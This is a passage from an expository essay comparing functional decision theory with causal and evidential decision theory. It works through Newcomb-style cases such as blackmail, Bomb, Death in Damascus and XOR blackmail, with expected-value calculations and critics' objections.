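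FDT reaches the same verdict as Gauthier and Meacham, but without an earlier promise or an imagined act of binding. The hitchhiker in the city intervenes on her decision function's output for the input "rescued". The driver's judgement depended on that output, so in the scenario where the output is to keep the money, she is probably still in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents act as they would ideally have precommitted to act. By the same reasoning, they conclude that an agent should refuse to pay some blackmailers even after the threat has been made.

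### Acts and policies

In the equation above, the agent chooses one output, for the input she has actually received. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in two notes that they prefer a version in which she intervenes on the whole function, but they left it out to keep the exposition simple. In that version, she selects a policy and then performs the act it assigns to what she has observed.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for choosing in this way. For each possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

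EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world. U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability that the history would come about if the agent implemented f. She finds the mapping f* with the highest value. On receiving an input X, she returns f*(X). None of the calculation depends on X, so she could do it once and never have to calculate an expected utility again. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the same idea as finding the best policy according to the agent's prior beliefs.

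With transparent boxes there are four policies, and the values follow from the two expressions already given:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take one box if B is full and both if it is empty. The act version leads to the same behaviour. An agent who sees an empty box and considers her output for "empty" finds that taking the $1,000 can only help her, because the prediction did not depend on what she would do in that case.

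In early 2010 Dai noticed a kind of problem on which the two versions give different results. Suppose someone makes two copies of an agent, labels them 1 and 2, and tells each copy its own label. Each must pick A or B without communicating, and each receives $10 if they pick differently. The copy labelled 1 considers its output for the input "1". If it assumes that the other copy's output will be the same, both choices appear to earn nothing. If it treats the other output as independent, it has no reason to prefer A to B. Choosing a policy solves the problem. The policy "pick A if your label is 1 and B if it is 2" earns each copy $10, as does the reverse, while picking the same letter for both labels earns nothing. The copies run the same procedure, so they break the tie between the two good policies in the same way, and each then makes the pick that the policy assigns to its label.

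The choice of version can matter even to a single agent facing a predictor, although Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they can tell, it matters only in problems with several agents. Suppose the transparent boxes problem is changed so that the predictor fills box B only if it expects the agent to take one box whatever she sees. The best policy is then to take one box in both situations, which is worth $990,000. An agent who chooses her outputs one at a time, however, might expect to take both boxes in both situations, which is worth $11,000. Changing only her output for "full" would reduce this to $10,990, because the predictor would still usually leave the box empty, and she would give up $1,000 whenever it made a mistake. Changing only her output for "empty" would reduce it to $10,010. She would see no reason to change either, so she could keep a policy worth about a ninetieth of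 the best one. An agent who compares whole policies avoids this problem, but she leaves $1,000 behind even when she can see that the other box is empty. Meacham's own theory makes a similar recommendation, which he counted among its counterintuitive results.

The policy version closely resembles Meacham's rule. In both, the agent evaluates a complete plan from her initial point of view and then carries out her current part of it, even if she never adopted the plan. They differ in whose acts a plan can cover. To help the advisors in their cubicles, Meacham needed a separate "global" version of his rule, whereas a policy in FDT already covers everyone who computes the same function. If all the advisors compute the same one, they can settle on a policy such as "recommend taking the piece if its number is 100 or lower", and advisor 37 will recommend taking his piece while advisor 101 recommends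 declining. They would also need a shared rule for stopping at a policy that is good enough, since no policy for dividing up Satan's apple is best. If the advisors reason in different ways, FDT helps advisor 37 no more than CDT does, and he recommends taking the piece.

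## Choices that bring a known loss: the critics' cases of 2018 and 2019

Under FDT, the hitchhiker who pays $1,000 has already benefited, because the driver judged her correctly and took her out of the desert. The agent who leaves $1,000 beside a full box still gets a million. Critics of FDT looked for cases without such a benefit. In most of them the predictor has made a mistake, so the agent accepts a loss for the sake of a disposition that has not helped her.

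Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended accepting a resubmission after major revisions. But the paper had already gone through one round of revision, and the editors rejected it. In 2018 Schwarz published his complaints on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory*. The philosopher William MacAskill followed with *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a note he described as sloppier than a philosophy paper. He hoped it would help explain why many LessWrong readers took FDT seriously while academic decision theorists did not.

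### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares had supplied one of the awkward cases themselves, from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once she starts it, and she does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program then sends the agent a letter.

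Followers of CDT and EDT who receive the letter will pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she can safely threaten them. Followers of either theory would gladly have committed in advance to refusing.

An FDT agent considers what her decision function should output for the input "letter". If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, the output "pay" costs $1,000 and the output "refuse" costs nothing, because the blackmailer foresees the refusal and sends no letter. The agent therefore chooses "refuse" and never has to act on it.

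The trouble starts when the blackmailer can make mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she always recognises people who would pay, but has a 0.0009 chance of wrongly predicting that someone else will. The expected losses are then:

Pay: 1 × $1,000 = $1,000.

Refuse: 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900.

The FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. She can work out that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. But her calculation still includes the 99.91% of cases in which the blackmailer would have judged her correctly and sent nothing.

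The two outputs have the same expected cost when the chance of a mistake is 0.1%, and above that she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she pays if the chance is 0.011%, but this appears to be a slip, since the expected cost of refusing would then be only $110. They may have meant 0.11%, which would make the expected cost $1,100.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such conclusions are odd, and they consider the suspicion that FDT agents are deluded about causation, since an FDT agent acts as though she could control mathematical functions and events in her own past. They reply that a CDT agent in a deterministic world has the same problem, because only one act is really possible for her, yet she chooses by imagining several. If it makes no sense to speak of controlling the output of a function, they argue, it makes no sense to speak of her controlling her act either. This may answer the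 charge of delusion, but it does not show that someone holding the letter should care about the cases in which she would not have received it.

Schwarz made this point with a case in which the blackmailer demands only $1. An indiscretion would ruin you if it became public, and a single payment would keep it secret. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting whether people will pay, but not infallible. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing will not deter anyone later. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz cannot see how this is relevant, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" when you decide.

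Schwarz also thought it misleading to say that the FDT agent asks what would happen if she refused. In ordinary English, that question covers only scenarios in which she refuses. But in most of the scenarios she considers, she does not refuse, because nobody has threatened her. He advised Yudkowsky and Soares to say plainly instead that the agent supposes something about the output of FDT.

Lowering the demand to $1 makes FDT's advice to refuse look worse, but FDT then gives that advice only if the predictor is more reliable. An FDT agent refuses only if the chance that the blackmailer wrongly threatens someone who would refuse is smaller than the payment divided by the damage. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, that chance must be below one in a million. Against the blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, she would refuse to pay $1,000 but would pay $1.

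Schwarz called the theory's advice insane, but did not think he had refuted the theory. He conceded that neither side could prove its judgement from premises the other would accept.

### Procreation

In Schwarz's other case, which has no predictor, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that the man would not exist, and he would much rather exist miserably than not at all.

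To use invented numbers, suppose that never existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life with children 80 and a happy life without them 100. Suppose also that he would certainly exist if FDT recommended having children, but would have only a 50% chance of existing if it did not. Then FDT assigns these values:

Have children: 80.

Have none: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

He therefore has children and is miserable. With these utilities, FDT recommends this whenever the chance that he would not have existed is above 20%. A follower of CDT or EDT takes his own existence for granted, compares 100 with 80, and stays childless. The man following FDT also knows that he exists, but he does not use this knowledge to rule out any possibilities, just as the agent with transparent boxes does not use the sight of the million.

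This case differs from blackmail because the man has received a benefit, his life. But he owes it to his father's decision, not to anyone's prediction of what he himself would decide. Schwarz objects that an FDT agent asks what would follow if FDT in general gave a certain recommendation, so she counts the effects of other people following it as well as the effects of her own dispositions.

A commenter on Schwarz's blog replied in January 2019 that the story is impossible. If having children made the father miserable too, he must have had them for the same reason as his son, which requires a grandfather who followed FDT and faced the same choice, and so on for each earlier generation. The first person in the line would have had no such reason and would have stayed childless, so none of the descendants would exist.

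Schwarz answered two days later that he had meant all his cases to be probabilistic, so nothing in them is impossible. This seems to be enough, because the regress assumes that every ancestor followed FDT and correctly believed that his own father had. In Schwarz's story, the man only has reason to believe that his father followed FDT. The line could have begun with someone who wanted children, and whose son wrongly believed he followed FDT. The son would then have had children for the reason FDT gives, and so might his descendants.

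The commenter also argued that, in a probabilistic version, FDT still does better because it makes the man more likely to exist. The blogger Heighn makes a similar reply in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, calling Schwarz's case unfair. In that case, a son who follows CDT exists because his father followed FDT, but avoids the loss that having children would bring him. Heighn changes the case so that the father follows whatever theory the son follows. Sons who follow FDT then exist and have children, while sons who follow CDT never exist because their fathers stayed childless.

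Heighn's version compares the families more fairly, but it does not help the man in the original story decide. His father's theory is already fixed, and he is alive. He has to have children, and so give up his happiness, only if he should treat his father's decision as depending on the same output as his own. Heighn's version gives him no further reason to treat it that way.

### Bomb

Later writers discuss MacAskill's case the most. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the empty Right box costs $100. The Left box is free, but it contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take Left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.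 She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, is the only person left in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for the Right box. FDT recommends Left. Let L be the amount of money the agent would give up to avoid burning to death. If her output on seeing the bomb is "Left", the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty. If it is "Right", she will almost certainly have to pay. Ignoring a term too small to matter, the expected losses are:

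Left: 10⁻²⁴ × L.

Right: $100.

Left has the smaller expected loss if L is less than $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶, or, as Heighn puts it, a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If she valued her life at $1,000,000, the expected loss from Left would be a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. As in mechanical blackmail, the rule is to accept the danger if the chance of a mistake is less than the fee divided by the loss. If she valued her life at the same amount but the predictor was wrong once in a thousand times, she would pay the $100.

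The calculation also assumes that the agent is completely certain of the predictor's record. Suppose that, before she saw the boxes, she thought there was a one in a billion chance that the supposed predictor was a murderer who puts a bomb in every Left box. Outputting "Left" would then have at least a one in a billion chance of killing her, so FDT would recommend it only if L were below $10¹¹. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the limit would be $1,000,000. MacAskill can stipulate the error rate, but a real person who read the note could hardly be more certain of it than this, so FDT would probably recommend paying.

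His description also leaves out what the simulated agent saw. As a commenter on his essay pointed out, if she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it. The real agent could then conclude from the bomb that the predictor had made a mistake. Her response to the bomb would not have been predicted, so it would have no effect on what the predictor did, and under FDT she should take Right. The case is a problem for FDT only if the predictor worked out what she would do on seeing a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) states this explicitly in a revised version called "Bomb*", where the Right box contains a harmless glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up.

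### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill draws from the case a general principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act will bring her should choose the act that brings the most. Expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, and she has none. The agent in this case knows that Left means burning to death and Right means losing $100.

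He anticipates the objection that a careful reasoner is never absolutely certain of anything. He answers that everything in an agent's evidence has probability 1 for her, and adds that one could state a similar principle for agents who are nearly certain.

Guaranteed Payoffs also applies outside the bomb case. The hitchhiker in the city and the agent looking at two full boxes are also certain what each act will bring. If they care only about the stated payoffs, the principle implies that the hitchhiker should keep the money and the agent should take both boxes. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker has a self-interested reason to pay must therefore reject or limit the principle.

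A critic can reject MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs and still take the Right box. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, an agent should honour a commitment only if she will do at least as well as if she had never made it. This test requires the hitchhiker to pay, but it does not require anyone to take the bomb, because an agent who keeps a commitment to Left will die, whereas without it she would have lost only $100. By the same test, the agent with the blackmail letter should pay. A critic can therefore use Bomb against FDT without agreeing with MacAskill about the hitchhiker, although she must explain why it matters whether the commitment has worked.

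### Judging the choice from before the prediction

Abram Demski, who defends theories like FDT, replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He judges a choice by the expected utility of the agent's policy, using the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, taking Left is the best policy. If MacAskill had described only a box containing a bomb and an empty box that costs $100, FDT would agree with the standard theories and recommend the empty one. But he also described a predictor and her error rate, and Demski thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way for agents to come to face it. He would evaluate agents on how they do across everything that could have happened to them.

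MacAskill had objected to this standard in his essay. Suppose you initially expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Your initial beliefs favour avocado, yet you should clearly choose hummus. Demski answered, much as Meacham did about the umbrella, that the best policy according to your initial beliefs is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. This seems right, but it shows only that Demski's standard gives sensible results when nobody has predicted the choice.

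Demski compares the agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, loses, then says the bet was irrational. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who similarly says that MacAskill's argument is like calling passengers morons for boarding a plane that crashed. Vaniver says we should judge them by what they knew when they boarded.

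These comparisons show that it would be reasonable to commit to Left beforehand, which a follower of CDT could also accept if the predictor had not yet made her prediction. But they leave out what makes Bomb difficult, which is that the agent in front of the boxes has not yet lost anything. The gambler has already lost his money, and the passengers can no longer leave the plane. The agent is like a passenger who is offered a parachute for $100 as the plane goes down. It would be strange for her to refuse it on the grounds that boarding had been a good decision.

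Demski's reply therefore depends on the assumption, which he states explicitly, that an agent should go on choosing from her earlier standpoint even when she knows how things have turned out. He accepts a version of Guaranteed Payoffs for agents who were certain from the start, but says that the agent in Bomb was not. MacAskill starts from the opposite assumption and applies the principle to what the agent is certain of when she chooses.

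### How rarely the bomb appears

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* puts more weight on how unlikely the situation is. People who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. Among a trillion trillion such people, on average one burns to death and the others take an empty box for free. Among as many people who would take Right, nobody dies, but nearly everybody pays, a total of about $10²⁶.

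Most people would rather belong to the first group. But this reply assumes that a theory's bad advice matters less if its followers rarely need it, and the agent looking at the bomb is one of the few who do. Which group is better to join depends on which agents do better on average, and that is not MacAskill's question. He can agree with his opponents about it and still think that the unlucky person should pay $100.

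Some defenders go further and say that the situation may not be real. One commenter on the 2021 defence argued that the description may refer only to the predictor's calculation, though most readers assume that the events in a thought experiment are happening. A predictor can work out what an agent would do on seeing a bomb even if no agent ever sees one. On this view, whether there is ever a real bomb depends on how the agent responds to the description. Another commenter objected that whatever is happening to an agent is real by definition.

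The LessWrong user dxu had made much the same reply to Schwarz's blackmail case in 2019, arguing that the person holding the letter might be a merely hypothetical version of you, and that whether you pay determines whether that is so. When a reader pointed this out to Schwarz in 2020, he answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He roughly understood dxu's point but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

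Schwarz's answer is hard to resist if "hypothetical" means that no one is having the experience, because then no one has to decide. The suggestion is more plausible if the predictor's calculation produces an actual thinker who sees a bomb and wonders what to do.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

MacAskill's predictor simulates the agent. If the simulated agent also sees a bomb and has the same thoughts, the agent cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left will burn no one and will lead the predictor to leave the box empty, which will save the real person $100. Because she cannot be certain what her act will bring about, taking Left need not violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

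This reply does not rely on subjunctive dependence, so it may appeal to a follower of CDT. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explain how it works in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real chooser or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Her expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even though she counts only the causal effects of her act.

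The same method gives a less definite result in Bomb. Suppose that the agent follows CDT, values the real person's life at $1,000,000, and cares about that person whether or not she is the simulation. If she expects to take Right, she should also expect the predictor to have foreseen it. The simulated agent and the real one would then both see a bomb, so she gives each possibility a probability of about one half:

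Left: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × (−$1,000,000) = −$500,000.

Right: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$100.

She takes Right, as she expected. Suppose instead that she expects to take Left. The simulated agent sees a bomb, but the real one will find an empty box in all but one case in a trillion trillion. So if she sees a bomb, she should be almost certain that she is the simulation. Taking Left will almost certainly do no harm, while taking Right would lead the predictor to plant a bomb, which would cost the real person at least $100. She therefore takes Left, again as she expected.

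A follower of CDT who accepts the simulation argument can therefore consistently take either box, depending on which one she expects to take. If she expects to take Right, the argument gives her no reason to take Left. This agrees with Cooper and colleagues' general result that, under certain conditions, CDT permits the policy that looks best in advance but may also permit others.

The argument also works only if a simulated agent cares about what happens to the real one. A commenter on MacAskill's essay, otherwise sympathetic to FDT, noticed that a person might be so selfish that she cares only about whichever of the two she turns out to be. She could reason that if she is a simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her to death. She should therefore take Right, however likely it is that she is the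 simulation. The commenter thought that people plausibly do have such values, and that a theory cannot represent these values if it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person is "me".

How the predictor makes her predictions also matters. If the predictor can work out what the agent will do without creating anything conscious, the agent knows that she is real because she is having experiences. FDT still tells her to take Left, since the prediction depends on the same function as her choice, but she can no longer hope to be the simulation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that nobody could predict people almost perfectly without simulating their thoughts. He adds that if consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell itself apart from the real person. Cooper and colleagues suggest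 that an agent might identify with an accurate prediction of herself, even without a literal simulation, because it matches her behaviour.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the argument helps FDT less than it seems to. For Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, Neal recommends taking one box if the predictor simulates people and both if she relies on ordinary statistics, and he concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version. If taking Left is reasonable because the agent is unsure whether she is a simulation, she does not need to treat her choice as the output of a function.

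### The written defences since 2021

Heighn avoids this difficulty by holding that the agent makes her decision both in her own head and in the predictor's simulation, whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* likewise answers that "Left" is the output with the best results, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also relies on subjunctive dependence. MacAskill can grant that the prediction and the choice come from the same procedure, but he denies that this gives someone who can already see the bomb a reason to choose "Left".

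*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes a way out. Everyone agrees that in cases like these it would have been good to bind oneself in advance. A person could therefore resolve, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to bind herself to do. If she later found the bomb, she would take Left out of loyalty to her past self, while admitting that her choice was irrational. The essay compares this to getting up early because one decided to the night before. The author does not accept this account in the end, and thinks the usual defence of FDT is closer to the truth.

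The proposal makes it easier to imagine a sane person taking the Left box, but it concedes MacAskill's main point, that taking it is irrational. It also applies to fewer people than FDT does, because someone who had never made the resolution would have no past self to be loyal to, and so no such reason to avoid paying the $100.

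## Whether FDT agents do better, and by what measure

People who defend taking the Left box in Bomb often argue that agents with that disposition do better on the whole, even though the unlucky one burns to death. Evidential and causal decision theorists were already disputing such comparisons in the 1970s.

### Why two-boxers are poor

In 1978 Gibbard and Harper, who defended causal decision theory, asked why its adherents aren't rich if they are so smart. Everyone expects one-boxers to leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Gibbard and Harper replied that the predictor foresees irrational choices and pays well for them, so the one-boxers' money does not show that they chose well. David Lewis gave the same reply in 1981.

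Meacham considers this reply consistent but unsatisfying. CDT implies that one-boxing is irrational, so its followers must describe the prize in this way. An evidential theorist will say instead that an act that predictably earns a million dollars is the rational one.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the reply works only against a theory we already distrust. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make these people rich by paying them and fining everyone else, but this would not persuade anyone to adopt the rule, because it gives bad advice almost everywhere else. EDT's refusal to smoke likewise gives us a separate reason to distrust it. But FDT recommends smoking, so calling its one-boxing irrational assumes what is in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the analogy, because the alphabet predictor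 pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that choice.

A better reply for causal theorists was to show that followers of EDT can end up poor too. Gibbard and Harper gave a case with transparent boxes, in which followers of both theories take both boxes and usually get $1,000. In 2008, Frank Arntzenius gave a case in which followers of CDT get richer than followers of EDT.

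### Ten baseball games

The Yankees are playing the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. The agent must bet on every game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she places each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it.

A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, whose announcement has no effect on the game:

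Yankees: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70.

Red Sox: 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $2 = −$0.70.

She bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to be $7 ahead after ten games. A follower of EDT takes the announcement into account. Whether she hears that she will win or lose, the Red Sox are the better bet, because winning on them pays $2 instead of $1 and losing costs her $1 instead of $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox, usually loses, and can expect to be $7 behind after ten games.

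Meacham concludes that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument does not favour EDT over CDT, unless one accepts the Binding Principle, under which losses suffered only by agents who cannot bind themselves do not count against a theory. A follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any announcement, and would win her $7. Being able to bind herself would not help a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its forecast before she was born, because she would see no point in committing to one box.

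An FDT agent who compares whole policies does well in both problems without committing herself in advance. If she switched teams according to the announcement, the predictor would sometimes have nothing true to tell her, so the case rules such policies out. She can then only bet always on the Yankees or always on the Red Sox, and she picks the Yankees.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that this pattern is general. They measure success by the average utility we would expect an agent to get if she faced a problem repeatedly. Someone about to face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion would do best by taking one box and then smoking, but neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends both.

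Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in all "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, and would do, in the problem at hand. They limit the claim to fair problems because somebody could always reward or punish the followers of a particular theory.

This restriction is hard to state in a way that excludes every rigged game. Suppose a game has two doors and pays $1,000 to anyone who picks a different door from the one that a copy of a certain FDT agent picks. The payment depends only on which doors are picked, not on anybody's reasons. But that FDT agent can never collect, because her copy always picks the same door, while a follower of CDT has a chance. Someone could build the same game around a copy of a CDT follower. Either games like this are fair and no theory does best in all fair problems,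 or the definition of fairness needs another clause to exclude them.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to the phrase "depends on". If the phrase refers to evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT, and evidential theorists will say this is the right standard. Causal theorists will say Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent does not control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, but he calls that reading "tailored to FDT".

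This objection shows that fairness can't serve as a neutral test between the theories. The individual cases still have some value, since a reader may find one theory's results absurd without having any view about fairness. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses its cases to prompt this reaction.

### A dollar to escape Death

Levinstein and Soares add dollar values to the story of Death and the two cities. The agent can stay in Damascus for free or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. Death, who predicts her perfectly, decided yesterday where to look for her.

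Suppose a follower of CDT begins by thinking that she is 90% likely to stay. She then thinks that Death is 90% likely to be in Damascus:

Stay: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100.

Flee: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899.

Fleeing looks better, so she becomes more confident that she will flee. But that makes it more likely that Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing loses some of its appeal. James Joyce argues that she should keep revising her probabilities until the calculation no longer gives her a reason to change them. If d is the probability that Death is in Damascus, she reaches this point when

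(1 − d) × $1,000 = d × $1,000 − $1,

which gives d = 0.5005. She is then 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee, and each option seems to be worth $499.50. According to Joyce, she may do either. Arntzenius holds that CDT tells her only what to believe at this point, not what to do.

The agent dies in either city, and fleeing also costs her a dollar. An FDT agent supposes that Death's location changes with the output of her decision function, so she values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1, and she stays. If life were worth $1,000,000 and the journey cost $1,000, the percentages would be the same and she would save $1,000 by staying.

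In Arif Ahmed's version of the problem, travel is free, and the agent can pay $1 for a coin whose fall Death cannot predict. Using the coin to choose her city raises her chance of surviving from zero to 50%. With survival worth $1,000, followers of FDT and EDT value the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and choosing either city without it at nothing, so they buy it. A follower of CDT also values the coin at $499, but she thinks that at least one of the cities gives her an even chance or better, so she values that city at $500 or more and doesn't buy the coin.

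Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would refuse the coin. Schwarz answers that most causal theorists do not think CDT goes wrong in such cases, and that he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. The doctoral thesis *Decision and Dependence* also defends CDT against the many objections of the past fifteen years or so and disputes the need for a new theory. A causal theorist can say that Death is already in one city or the other, and that the coin will not move him or reveal where he is, so it gives the agent nothing she could not get for free by picking a city herself.

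This is a weaker defence than the one causal theorists can give in Newcomb's problem. There, a friend who could see into the box would want the agent to take both boxes whatever was inside. A friend who could see where Death is would not want her to buy the coin either, but would want her to go to the other city. She cannot work out which city that is, and knows only that she will pick wrongly without the coin.

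### Rival notions of dominance

Levinstein and Soares's next case shows that a better account of deliberation would not let a CDT agent buy the coin. The agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Living forever is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501 to her. She therefore ends up $500 ahead if she dies there and $1 behind if she survives.

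| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities have a higher payoff than Olympus in every column, so every standard version of CDT rules out climbing it. CDT agents die in a city and get nothing, while FDT and EDT agents climb the mountain, meet Death there and get $500.

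Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem but offer their own counterexamples to causal dominance. They argue for two-boxing from a different principle, which connects rational choice with guidance and with getting the most actual value. The agent in front of the two boxes has an obvious kind of guidance that the agent hiding from Death lacks, since she knows which option is worth more. So even if Olympus refutes causal dominance, it may not refute two-boxing.

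*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay in defence of FDT, argues that each of the three theories violates some plausible principle about better and worse options:

- EDT violates the principle that you should prefer an option if you would prefer it however some matter outside your causal control turned out.
- CDT violates the principle that you should not choose an option that is bound to leave you with less than another option would have let you secure.
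- FDT violates the principle that you should not choose an act that is certain to bring you less than another act is certain to bring. MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs is close to this.

EDT's violation occurs in Newcomb's problem. An agent who follows EDT takes only the opaque box when she doesn't know what it contains, but she would take both boxes if she learned its contents, whether it was full or empty. If the predictor is nearly perfect, she would therefore pay up to $998,999 to avoid being told what is in the opaque box.

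CDT's violation takes two steps, in a case the essay adapts from Jack Spencer. There are three boxes, and box 3 always contains $40. If the predictor expected the agent to take box 1 or box 2, it left that box empty and put $100 in the other of the two. If it expected her to take box 3, it put $50 in each of boxes 1 and 2. Boxes 1 and 2 therefore always contain $100 between them, and a follower of CDT must value at least one of them at $50 or more, so she never takes the $40 and almost always opens an empty box.

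Now suppose she can first choose between two rooms. In one, she gets $10 (an invented figure). In the other, she plays the game with the boxes, and the predictor makes its forecast only after she enters. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she expects to win about $1 from the boxes, so she takes the $10. She could have entered the other room and picked up $40, as an FDT agent does.

A follower of CDT might resolve in advance to take box 3 and then stick to that. The essay replies that if resolve can justify this, it can also justify taking only one transparent box when both are full, a choice FDT's critics call irrational.

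FDT's own violations include leaving $1,000 beside a full box and taking the bomb. The essay argues that these are easier to accept because an FDT agent almost never faces the bomb, whereas a CDT agent takes the $10 every time she faces the two rooms. This argument again relies on averages. The essay also concedes that someone can give up the third principle without accepting FDT, as Gauthier does.

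### XOR blackmail

Levinstein and Soares's main case against EDT concerns a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000 in damage. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if she either has termites or will pay, but not both (a relation logicians call XOR). The homeowner has just received the letter, which explains this rule.

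A follower of EDT pays because, given the letter, paying means the house is sound and she loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has termites and loses $1,000,000. A follower of CDT refuses because paying will not remove any termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because her output influences whether she receives a letter but not whether she has termites.

To compare the two policies, let t be the probability that she has termites. If her policy is to pay, the letter comes only when the house is sound. If her policy is to refuse, it comes only when the house is infested, and she never sends any money. The expected losses are:

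Pay: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000.

Refuse: t × $1,000,000.

The paying policy costs an extra $1,000 multiplied by the probability that there are no termites. If t is 1%, a payer expects to lose $10,990 and a refuser $10,000. (Levinstein and Soares's own equations charge the payer $1,000 whether or not she gets a letter, which makes the difference a flat $1,000, but the verdict is the same.)

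These figures average over everyone who has heard such a rumour. Among people who actually receive a letter, the payers lose $1,000 each and the refusers lose $1,000,000 each, so the followers of EDT are much richer. They could ask FDT agents why they aren't rich. FDT agents must answer that the comparison is skewed by who receives the letter, since it goes only to payers with sound houses and refusers with ruined ones. That seems correct, but it means that a defender of FDT cannot simply compare the wealth of two groups in the same situation and must also say which people belong in the comparison.

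The *Trilemma* essay describes a variant in which the payer loses whether or not she has termites. The homeowner is 50% sure that she has termites, which would cost her $100,000. Everyone who has termites or would pay $1,000 receives an email saying that at least one of these is true of them. A recipient who refuses to pay can be sure that she has termites, so EDT values refusing at −$100,000. A recipient who pays has learned nothing about her house, so EDT values paying at −$1,000 − 0.5 × $100,000 = −$51,000. She therefore always pays, and ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had been disposed to refuse.

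### What evidential theorists can say

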